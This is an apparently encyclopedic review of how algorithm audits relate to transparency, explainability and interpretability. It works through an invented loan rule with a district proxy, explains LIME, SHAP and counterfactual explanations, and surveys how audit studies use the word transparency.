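# Transparency, explainability and interpretability in algorithm auditing

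## What an algorithm audit is and what an explanation method produces

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an algorithmic system against a stated expectation or standard, usually to find harm. The system may be a search engine, a feed that ranks posts, a score that banks or courts use, or a chatbot. Three related terms are common in writing on audits. Transparency is the umbrella term for openness to scrutiny and has several meanings. Explainability is the capacity to give understandable reasons for a particular output. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model, the mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs, computes its results. Many researchers expect explanations to help audits, because an auditor who can see the reasons for a decision should be better able to find the harm in it. Whether they do depends on what the audit needs and what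 the explanation contains.

"Audit" has no settled definition. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes use of the term as inexact, with discussion of audits overlapping with discussion of transparency. A workable recent definition comes from *Auditing AI* (2026), an MIT Press book by a group of researchers called the Marquand House Collective. It defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). An auditor therefore needs a claim, expectation or standard to assess the system against. The definition does not require the auditor to know how the system works inside, and most auditors do not. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, contrasts financial auditors, to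 whom a company must hand its records, with AI auditors, who typically work from the outside without the company's cooperation.

Algorithm auditing descends from studies of discrimination in housing and hiring. Researchers send employers equivalent résumés, some from an "Emily" and some from a "Lakisha", and count the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed using a similar design to study internet platforms. It begins with SABRE, the flight reservation system built by American Airlines. Before the ranking criteria were disclosed, travel agents and rival airlines noticed from the listings that the first flight was often an American one, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Investigations followed, and in 1984 a federal rule required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

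### Who audits, when and how

An auditor may work inside or outside the organisation that built or runs the system, whether that is a firm or a public body. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) distinguish external auditors, who work for the organisation under contract, from third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists or non-profits, who do not. Auditors with more access tend to be less independent. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a policy group, puts people with direct and privileged access to a system at the low end of its scale of independence. When a product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos prefers to call it "evaluation" or "assurance".

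Before deployment, auditors test a system on the uses its builders expect, and outsiders need an invitation or a legal right to take part. After deployment, auditors can examine what the system has done, either once, at intervals or continuously.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviews past audits and sorts their methods into five types. In a code audit, researchers obtain the program and analyse it. In a direct scrape, they query a platform systematically and record the responses. In a sock puppet audit, they write programs that impersonate users. A carrier puppet audit also uses such programs, but they affect the live system and may affect real people. In a crowdsourced audit, researchers hire real users to test the system.

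Only the code audit involves looking inside the algorithm, and Sandvig and colleagues doubted that it would achieve much. No programmer writes a line that checks for race and then discriminates, and bad behaviour may appear only when the code runs on a particular set of data. Reddit, the discussion site, had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. One of the programmers' main tactics was to run data through the code and watch the result, which is a form of output testing.

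### Access, protected attributes and proxies

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs, which anyone who types into a chatbot has. White-box access is access to the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and to its internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also includes the freedom to train the model further. Casper and colleagues call partial views, such as seeing the probabilities behind an answer, grey-box access. They class source code, training data and documentation separately, as outside-the-box access. Diakopoulos counts source code as white-box, so "white-box access" can mean different things in two audit reports. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, while Casper and colleagues want considerably more.

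A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which anti-discrimination rules restrict decisions. Results can still reflect a protected attribute after it is removed from the inputs, because another input that correlates with it may act as a proxy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of scores that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these scores use age and criminal history but not race, yet both inputs correlated with race in all the data that Rudin and colleagues had.

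### A loan rule and a paired test

An invented lender will make this concrete. It approves a loan if

$$\text{income} - \text{debt} - 10 \times \text{district flag} \geq 20,$$

with money in thousands. The flag is 1 for a district where most residents belong to a minority, and 0 elsewhere. The rule has no entry for ethnicity, but the flag is a proxy for it.

An applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 20 and a flag of 1 gets a score of 15, and the lender refuses the application. If the same application is submitted with the flag at 0, the score is 25 and the lender approves it.

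That is already an audit. Two people with the same income and the same debt should get the same answer wherever they live, and the lender's system fails that test. The auditor needed only black-box access and two answers, one refusal and one approval, without the scores. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes the older studies this kind of test comes from, in which researchers recorded encounters between landlords and matched testers. A landlord may turn a tester away for any number of reasons, so the researchers needed many encounters to establish a trend. A fixed rule, by contrast, always returns the same answer to the same application, so a single pair proves that the flag decided this case.

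A single pair does not measure how far the problem reaches. The flag changes the outcome only where income minus debt is at least 20 and below 30. An auditor who tried an income of 60 and a debt of 20 would see two approvals and might wrongly conclude that the district plays no part. The definition includes the word "systematic" because the auditor has to send pairs across the whole range of incomes and debts. The auditor also has to suspect that the district is worth varying, and has to find out who lives there from a source other than the lender.

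### What explanation methods compute

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, produce feature attributions, which assign each input a score for its contribution to an output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The method takes one case and makes many altered copies of it. It sends each copy to the model, records the output, and gives more weight to the copies that lie closest to the original. Then it fits a simple model, usually a linear one with only a few inputs, to those weighted results. In symbols, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

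$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the model under study, $z$ runs over the altered copies, $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness of a copy to the original case $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The weights in $g$ are the explanation.

If the lender returns scores, LIME can recover the loan rule almost exactly: plus 1 for income, minus 1 for debt, minus 10 for the flag. If the lender returns only approvals and refusals, the weights depend on the applicant's own values. For an applicant with an income of 90 and a debt of 10, the lender approves nearly every altered copy, so the flag gets a weight near zero. This is a reasonable account of that one decision, but it would mislead anyone who took it for an account of the rule. LIME needs only black-box access, because it computes its explanation from the same kind of queries that an auditor could send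 directly.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and notes how far each revelation moves the expected output. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

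$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before input $i$. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other division of credit in this class has three properties they thought desirable, one of which is that the credits add up to the output. For a linear model with independent inputs, the sum simplifies to the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

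Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 15, and 30% of applicants come from flagged districts. The average score is then 32, and the refused applicant's score of 15 breaks down as follows.

| Input | Weight in the rule | Applicant | Average | SHAP credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 45 | 50 | −5 |
| Debt | −1 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| District flag | −10 | 1 | 0.3 | −7 |

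The credits sum to −17, the change from 32 to 15. They also depend on the comparison group. If every applicant in the lender's data came from a flagged district, the average flag would be 1 and the flag's credit would be zero, even though the rule was the same.

A counterfactual explanation does without shares of credit. It states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. To find such statements they search for a new input $x'$ that brings the output to the desired value $y'$ while staying close to the original $x$, by minimising

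$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

and raising $\lambda$ until the output is near enough to the target. The distance $d$ that they suggest divides the change in each input by that input's typical spread and adds up the results, which favours answers that alter few inputs.

The refused applicant has at least three counterfactuals: an income of 50, a debt of 15, or a flag of 0. All three are true, and the choice of distance measure determines which is closest. The first two leave out the district. Wachter and colleagues wrote that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the decision was independent of race. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One black student had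 an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. The counterfactual that brought the prediction up to the average raised the exam score to 33.4 and the earlier grades from 3.3 to 3.4, and changed the student's race to white. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race.

Explaining a model after the fact differs from using one simple enough to read. Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation is a second model, which cannot match the original everywhere, since otherwise nobody would need the original. The second model can also reproduce the outputs and still be wrong about their source. For example, a risk score might use only age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race, an approximation of the score could be fairly accurate and yet give "because they are black" as the reason for a prediction. That explanation would lack faithfulness, which is agreement with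 what drives the model's output. Rudin would use readable models instead. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score widely used in American courts, which takes in more than 130 factors but predicts re-arrest only as well as a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, as with the loan rule, where anyone who can see the rule can see the 10-point deduction.

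### The claim and its four premises

The claim that explanations help auditors detect harm dates back at least to LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It scored 94% on messages held back from training, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in message headers and has nothing to do with either subject. *Beyond XAI* (2023) suggests that explanations might also help detect discrimination by exposing links between protected attributes and other inputs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, argues that a model can pass every standard fairness test on its outputs and still reach those outputs by unfair reasoning.

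Early on, Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions would. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) argues that post-hoc explanations should help diagnose unfairness but often do not.

The claim depends on four premises, and it fails in any audit where one of them is false.

1. The explanation adds information. It has to contain something that the auditor could not get as easily from the outputs. In the loan case, two applications had already exposed the flag.
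2. The auditor can rely on it. A lender that sends the refused applicant only "an income of 50 would have been enough" has said something true and kept the district out of sight.
3. It bears on the harm. Suppose the lender deletes the flag, and minority applicants still have lower incomes on average. The lender will go on refusing them more often, and each explanation will cite income, accurately. The harm is in the refusal rates, which no explanation of a single decision contains.
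4. The auditor can use it. A credit of −7 beside the word "district" is worth something only to a person who notices it, knows what the district stands for, and so finds a harm that the same person would have missed without it.

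## Five things audit studies call transparency

People who say that an audit serves transparency commonly mean one or more of five things: an explanation of a decision, disclosure by the audited company (the firm or public body that built or runs the system), exposure of the system's behaviour through outsiders' tests, a model whose working a person can follow, and records from which someone can reconstruct a past decision. A company can supply one of these and withhold the rest, so readers learn very little from the claim that an audit "increased transparency" unless the author specifies which of the five increased.

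### The five meanings

Disclosure is information about a system that the audited company releases. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) mostly use transparency in this sense in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Both work with Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted recommendations on what companies should publish. They start from a September 2026 report in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described misuse it had disrupted, including a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A reader can learn a good deal from such a report without learning anything about how Claude works.

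Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting to judge whether a disclosure is good enough. A company has to disclose whatever is material, meaning anything that could reasonably change a reader's decision if omitted or misstated. Whether a disclosure passes therefore depends on who is reading it. Investors want to know about risks to the company's finances and civil society organisations about harm to people, and a benchmark score that helps a researcher may mean little to an investor. The company writes the disclosure, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether it is complete.

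Outsiders can also reveal a system's behaviour without the provider's help. *Path To Gain Functional Transparency In Artificial Intelligence With Meaningful Explainability* (2023) calls algorithm audits a "transparency tool" and adds that auditors typically work without the provider's assistance because providers often prohibit auditing in their terms of service. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), such audits require no knowledge of the system's design.

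This succeeds when the outsiders can state which inputs go with which outputs, and somebody else can repeat the test with the same result. The pair of loan applications in the previous section met that standard. Such tests mainly benefit the people the system treats worse, and the journalists and regulators who take up their case. The company loses control over what becomes known. But the work takes time, and the 2018 survey describes it as hard to extend to many algorithms.

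An applicant refused by a lender wants something narrower, the reason for that refusal. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) uses "local transparency" for an explanation of one decision in its context, and "global transparency" for an explanation of the entire system. The reason has to be true of the decision and understandable to the applicant. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, adds two requirements for explanations meant to help people contest a decision. The explanation has to make claims that someone could show to be false, and there has to be a way to change the decision if someone does. "You did not meet our criteria" fails the first requirement, but "An income of 50 would have been enough" passes it, because an applicant can apply again with that income and see. Such an explanation mainly benefits the applicant, because an auditor who reads one letter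 learns about only one case.

Transparency can also be a property of the model. In the strictest version that Lipton considers, a model is transparent if a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person could do this for the loan rule with pencil and paper. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, and that estimates of a reasonable time could differ, perhaps by several orders of magnitude.

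A model that people can follow benefits whoever has it. Lipton describes a model, from work by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and rated those with asthma as lower risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care, making the estimate wrong. Checking the model's accuracy on past patients would have missed this problem, but a doctor who could see the weight it gave asthma might have caught it.

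Finally, traceability concerns the records kept about a decision. The European Union's expert group on AI, as quoted in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), wants thorough documentation of the data sets and processes behind a decision "to allow for traceability and an increase in transparency". *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) defines traceability as whether decisions "can be reconstructed and understood", which combines two requirements. Reconstruction by itself is clear enough to test. An investigator picks a past decision and looks for the input, the model version that processed it, the output, and any step a person took before the decision went out. If the company has kept that model version, rerunning it on the recorded input should give the recorded output.

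In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish between records *from* a system, such as logs of what it did, and records *about* it, such as risk assessments, training data and notes on how an organisation commissioned it. An investigator could replay the loan refusal using the logs and the archived rule, but would need records about the system to find out who put the district flag into the rule, and why. Both kinds of record help investigators, regulators and, when something breaks, the company's own engineers. Many organisations lack such records. One practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reported that colleagues copied AI-generated content into their work with no trace of where it came from.

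### Hard cases

Five cases show how far these meanings come apart. In each, assume that the company does nothing beyond what the description mentions.

A platform publishes the code that ranks its posts, but neither the weights, which set how much each signal counts, nor the data from which it learned them. The code might contain this line:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{likes} + w_2 \times \text{replies}.$$

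One post has 100 likes and 5 replies, and another has 40 likes and 25 replies. If likes and replies each have a weight of 1, the first post ranks first, by 105 to 65. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the second ranks first, by 290 to 150. The published code is accurate in both cases. A reader learns from it that the platform counts replies, but cannot work out which post the platform would put on top. This is disclosure of only part of the system, and nobody outside can follow the model because the weights are missing.

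Suppose the lender from the previous section keeps its rule secret and gives no reasons for its refusals. The rule has three inputs and anyone on the staff could apply it by hand, but applicants know nothing about it. Real scoring models can be simple too. Lipton notes that FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, much as the loan rule does. FICO's staff can interpret the model whether or not borrowers ever see the weights. People often use "black box" for both secret models and complicated ones, but the two should be distinguished because a simple model can also be secret.

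In a third version, the lender still hides the rule but writes to the refused applicant, who has an income of 45, a debt of 20 and a home in a flagged district, that an income of 50 would have been enough. The applicant now has a true reason, but neither the applicant nor an auditor can tell from it whether the model is one line of arithmetic or a neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of learned weights. If a second refused applicant has an income of 35 and the same debt but lives outside the flagged districts, the lender truthfully writes that an income of 40 would have been enough. Anyone who compares the two letters can see the 10-point deduction for flagged districts, and has then tested the system's behaviour using the reasons for two individual decisions.

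A sock puppet study can find a pattern that nobody can explain. In 2015, Datta and colleagues reported that Google showed ads for highly paid jobs to men more often than to women. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) cites this finding in its discussion of algorithmic transparency. Datta and colleagues made the pattern public, but they could not determine from the outside who had caused it. Researchers in such a study record what the system displayed, but nobody could reconstruct from those records how it chose what to display.

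None of these cases involves traceability. A bank has traceability if it scores applicants with a large neural network and stores every input, output and version of the network. Its staff can replay any refusal and still not know why the network produced it. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* suggests traceability as a minimum requirement when a full explanation is not possible.

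| Case | Disclosure | Behaviour exposed by outsiders | Reasons for one decision | Model a person can follow | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking code without weights or data | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Short scoring rule, kept secret | No | No | No | Yes, for staff | No |
| True reason from a secret model | Only to the applicant | No, until applicants compare letters | Yes | Outsiders cannot tell | No |
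| Sock puppet study of an unexplained pattern | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Logged neural network | No | No | No | No | Yes, for staff |

Published definitions often put several of these columns under one heading. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, has a transparency dimension that covers explainability, interpretability, traceability and reproducibility. An assessor who gave the logged network a single transparency grade would have to decide how far good records make up for a model that nobody can follow, and readers could not tell from the grade what the assessor had decided. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) lists interpretability as a part of transparency but also says that a system can be transparent without being interpretable, and both statements can be true only if transparency has a different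 meaning in each.

Other papers define these terms differently. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) uses explainability and interpretability as synonyms and treats both as parts of transparency. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) lists explainability as a separate value and places it opposite privacy in a circular framework to show that the two can conflict. Any of these schemes works within a single paper, but the differences cause confusion when a reader carries a result from one paper to another.

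### How 93 audit studies use the word

*Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) is the fullest survey of usage. The researchers searched four databases for papers that combined "auditing" with a term for AI or algorithms and found 3,331 records. Screening titles, abstracts and keywords left 343, and reading the full texts left 110. They added 30 papers from the reference lists of those 110, then kept the 93 that discussed at some length at least one ethical principle or requirement from the EU expert group. All 93 appeared before March 2022, so the sample predates ChatGPT and the chatbot audits that followed it.

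Transparency was the second most discussed principle, after fairness. Laine and colleagues put the number of studies that discuss it at 54 in one place and 53 in another, against 83 or 84 for fairness. The count is less informative than it looks because a study qualified if it linked any of eight terms to AI auditing: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure or showing. A paper about publishing company documents and a paper about readable models would both have counted. The share, about 58%, also partly reflects how the sample was selected, since a sustained discussion of transparency was one way for a paper to be included. Laine and colleagues recognized the risk of circularity and used a different list of principles for the analysis, but that list also contains transparency. Adding the 47 excluded papers to the total would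 lower the share for 54 studies to 39%.

Several of the collected definitions describe disclosure, such as the availability of information "without loss, noise, delay, or distortion". One, from EU data protection law, gives people a right to information about the logic of an automated decision, which is closest to reasons for a single decision. Another concerns models that a person can follow, and defines transparency as the degree to which a model is understandable by itself. Yet another requires that people can explain, interpret and reproduce a system's decisions, which covers three of the five meanings.

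None of the definitions clearly includes what outsiders expose by testing, although this is the main thing an external audit can deliver. It appears instead among four perspectives on transparency that Laine and colleagues found in the studies. Some studies linked transparency to general principles such as fairness and accountability. Some treated auditing as the way to put transparency into practice and get better technology. Others valued transparency as a means of reducing harm, or of improving responsibility and explainability. If auditing puts transparency into practice, then transparency is a product of the audit. Yet Laine and colleagues also describe it as a precondition, writing that transparency is crucial for auditing because it exposes a system's inner workings. The two claims are consistent if transparency means something different in each, since an auditor may need disclosure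 to begin and may produce exposed behaviour at the end.

The studies also differed in whom they meant to help. Laine and colleagues counted 31 aimed at developers and deployers, 30 at the wider public, 23 at auditors and 16 at regulators, with some overlap. These groups can want different things from transparency. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* summarises an analysis by Weller in which developers want to understand how the algorithm works, users want to know what the system is doing and why, and deployers want consumers to feel safe and comfortable. A deployer can reassure consumers without anyone checking the system for faults. Laine and colleagues conclude that most of the principles in this literature have no established definition and that the field needs to systematise them.

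### Kinds of opacity and kinds of interpretability

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity that prevent people from seeing how an algorithm reaches its results. The first is deliberate secrecy, by which a firm or a state protects a trade secret or keeps people from gaming the system. The second is technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code, so publishing it does not help them directly. The third comes from machine learning itself and from the scale at which it is useful. Burrell's example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the network does not divide the task into such steps, so even a skilled reader with full access finds no reasons of a familiar kind.

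Each kind of opacity calls for a different remedy. Disclosure is enough when secrecy is the only obstacle, as with the lender's hidden rule. When the obstacle is technical illiteracy, disclosure helps only if someone with the skills, such as an expert auditor or a technically trained journalist, reads the material on the public's behalf. Disclosure does little about the opacity of a large learned model such as the bank's network, which would remain opaque even if the bank published everything. The options there are to build a simpler model or to study the existing one's behaviour from outside.

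Lipton divides interpretability, which many papers claimed for their models without defining, into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation concerns further information extracted from the model afterwards, such as a text, a picture, an approximation around one case like LIME's, or a set of similar cases. The reasons for a single decision, which other authors class as transparency, are therefore usually post-hoc explanation in Lipton's scheme.

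Lipton divides transparency into three levels. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole of it. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether someone can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Audit studies use the same phrase far more loosely, for openness about algorithms in general. A model can have one of Lipton's three properties and lack another. Researchers understand the training of linear models very well, but nobody can work through a linear model with ten thousand inputs. A person can work through a short linear model, but if its inputs are heavily processed, its weights may mean nothing to them.

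For this reason Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are inherently interpretable. Even a weight that is easy to read can mislead. For example, a model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, if the lender added average local income to its rule and refitted the weights, the weight on the district flag might shrink or change sign while the refusals stayed much the same. An auditor needs to know what else is in the model before treating a weight as evidence about discrimination.

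Lipton is even more suspicious of post-hoc explanations. People offer them all the time, and admissions officers have justified discriminatory decisions by citing virtues such as leadership or originality. Someone who tunes an algorithm's explanations until people like them may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. Lipton advises authors who claim that a model is transparent to say in which sense and show it directly, and those who offer post-hoc explanations to state their purpose and provide evidence that they achieve it.

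Lipton still warns against choosing a simpler model with less predictive power merely to satisfy a prejudice against new methods, for example in medicine, where a more accurate model might save lives. How often simpler models are less accurate is an empirical question. In Rudin's comparison of COMPAS with three short rules, the rules were no less accurate.

### Seeing a system and holding it to account

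Ananny and Crawford argue that even if a company provided transparency in every sense, this would not amount to accountability. They say most demands for transparency assume that observing a system gives insight, that insight gives the knowledge needed to govern it, and that whoever can see into a system can therefore hold it to account. They trace the ideal of transparency back to the Enlightenment and set out ten limits to it.

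Some of transparency's limits concern power. Exposure works by shame, so an organisation that does not fear shame can carry on. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. Transparency also places a heavy burden on individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and act on it. A company can exploit this by releasing so much material that readers never reach the part that matters. Openness can also do harm, for example by exposing a vulnerable group to a hostile authority.

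Access to a system also does not guarantee understanding. When Google's photo application labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the design could not say exactly where the fault lay. Even with the source code, training data and test data, an observer has only a snapshot of a system that may change next week. Ananny and Crawford extend this point to auditing, since a single audit misses earlier versions. They propose looking *across* a system instead of inside it, at the code together with the people, institutions and rules that make it effective.

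Ananny and Crawford argue from examples, so they show that seeing is not enough but not how often transparency fails. They also allow that access to code may be necessary. Of the five meanings, their objections about knowledge apply mainly to disclosure and to models that a person is supposed to follow, since these rely on looking inside the system. A tester who works from outputs can document a harm without understanding its cause, but the objection about power applies to that tester as much as to anyone. For example, travel agents saw the bias in the listings of SABRE, the airline reservation system from the previous section, without seeing the code. The bias became a matter for regulation because a government had authority over the airlines.

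Chappidi and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's model of accountability to show what transparency leaves out. In this model, an *actor* owes an account of its conduct to a *forum*, such as a regulator or a court, which can examine the account and respond. Transparency in any of the five senses contributes material for the account but does not create the forum. *Transparent to whom*, a paper accepted in 2018, similarly asks who is supposed to be looking, and concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. This conclusion extends Ananny and Crawford's argument as much as it replies to it.

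*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) defines traceability to cover how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, and connects those records to the goals of governance. Kroll compared requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world with the available tools, and found gaps between the two. Kroll aimed to specify how, when and why transparency can serve accountability, whereas Ananny and Crawford had mostly shown that it may not. Traceability records also partly answer the objection about time, because an investigator can go back to the version of the system that made the decision.

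Record-keeping creates problems of its own. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found tensions between what organisations want to record for themselves and what outsiders require. They also found that employees resisted the new practices. Staff who know what the records will contain may change how they work or look for ways around the record-keeping. The records also often hold personal information about the people who use a system or are subject to it, so record-keeping meant to protect these people can add to their surveillance.

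Even with a perfect record, someone still has to judge whether the recorded decisions were justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that software engineering standards set a high goal for traceability. Under one definition, each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing". For the lender, this would mean a file showing who added the district flag, when, and the stated reason, perhaps that defaults were higher there. The file would not settle whether that reason justified refusing an applicant who would have got the loan at another address.

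## What audit studies promise about transparency and what they measure

Most published audits test what a system does to people, and few examine who put something like the district flag into it, or why. Many open with a complaint about opaque algorithms. A reader could reasonably expect such an audit to make the algorithm less opaque, but whether it does depends on what the researchers measured.

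### What the reviews count

Bandy screened the titles and abstracts of 503 papers, added 36 papers from other sources, and ended with 62 studies that had investigated a public algorithmic system for potentially harmful behaviour. Each study got one main code, and none of the codes was for opacity. Bandy coded 29 studies as distortion (such as slanted search results), 21 as discrimination, 7 as misjudgement (wrong predictions or classifications), and 5 as exploitation (improper use of personal information or of other people's content).

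Bandy's selection explains part of this. The definition required a harmful behaviour, and Bandy excluded nine studies of how people perceive algorithms and five on how an organisation developed its system. But Bandy based the codes on the problems that researchers named in their papers, so the absence also suggests that few of them treated opacity as the main harm. Some studies did find opacity, but they are hard to spot in the totals because Bandy filed them under other problems. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, showed that sensitive browsing affected Google's ads without appearing on the page meant to disclose such influences, and Bandy filed the study under exploitation. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, found that Facebook gave misleading reasons for its ads, and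 Bandy filed that study under distortion.

Only 4 of the 62 studies audited code. Researchers queried systems directly in 30, recruited real users in 16 and used sock puppets in 12. In one of the code audits, Matthews and colleagues examined a program that New York City used to analyse DNA samples. A supposedly minor change to its rule for discarding data had made it exclude more people who had contributed to a sample and include more who had not. Because they had the code, they could attribute the errors to that rule.

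In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) extended the count to 176 audits of online platforms published by the end of 2024. They open by attributing the rise of auditing to the spread of "intransparent algorithms". They sort the studies by Bandy's four harms and by nine narrower problems, including personalisation, harmful content and price discrimination. None of these thirteen categories is opacity. Distortion accounts for more than two-thirds of the audits in every year since 2018.

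Only one of the 176 studies examined code, which came from 59 open-source news apps. The number is low partly because auditors lack access to code and partly because Urman and colleagues excluded systems that ordinary people cannot use directly, such as DNA analysis and criminal risk scores.

Transparency appears in classifications of auditors' tools. Kun describes a review by Ojewale and colleagues of 435 such tools, sorted into seven stages of an audit. In one stage, auditors gather information through "transparency infrastructure", such as an interface that a company publishes for queries. In another, they collect data from outside because they cannot query the system directly. In this scheme, auditors use transparency to produce an assessment of the system's performance.

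### What individual audits promised and measured

Sandvig and colleagues' 2014 proposal set the pattern for audit studies. According to Kun, it meets a requirement of accountability, that anyone holding an actor to account must first gain insight into its actions. Transparency here means that outsiders expose the system's behaviour. A paired test fits this aim because it records what the system does.

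*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) makes a stronger claim for the same methods, introducing audits as ways to shed light on the "inner workings" of complex algorithms. Yet auditors who use scraping, sock puppets or crowdsourcing, all of which it lists, see only outputs. An audit of disclosed code, also on the list, is the only approach that would reveal the inner workings.

Audits of face-analysis products kept closer to what they could measure. Bandy recounts Buolamwini's 2018 test of products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Face++ made errors on 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.5% of darker-skinned women. In a 2019 follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini looked for improvements in commercial products and argued that "publicly naming and disclosing performance results of biased AI systems" can directly improve those systems. Here the auditors disclose each group's error rates to the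 public. The follow-up tested what publicity had achieved as well as how the products performed. It judged companies by whether they had narrowed the gaps between groups, which they could do without telling anyone how their products work.

In 2019, Ali and colleagues separated two decisions that determine who sees an ad on Facebook. The advertiser chooses an audience, and Facebook's delivery algorithm chooses people within it. Bandy reports that Ali and colleagues found cases in which an advertiser targeted people with opposing political views, but Facebook was still more likely to show people ads that matched their own politics. They detected this effect of the delivery algorithm by observing who received the ads, and did not learn how the algorithm chose those people.

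Auditors sometimes find the reason for a pattern. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 audit of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted future costs rather than medical need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses. With a closer measure of need, the share of Black patients among those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The auditors traced the fault to what the designers had chosen to predict, without having to explain how the model combined its inputs.

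Recent audits of TikTok often treat opacity as a reason for choosing a method. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors, describes recommender systems as largely closed to inspection and concludes that auditors must infer their properties from behaviour. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) calls ad targeting a black box and then measures how a user's type of interaction and device price affect the ads. Researchers with these motives need to measure the algorithm's behaviour accurately, but they do not have to explain the algorithm.

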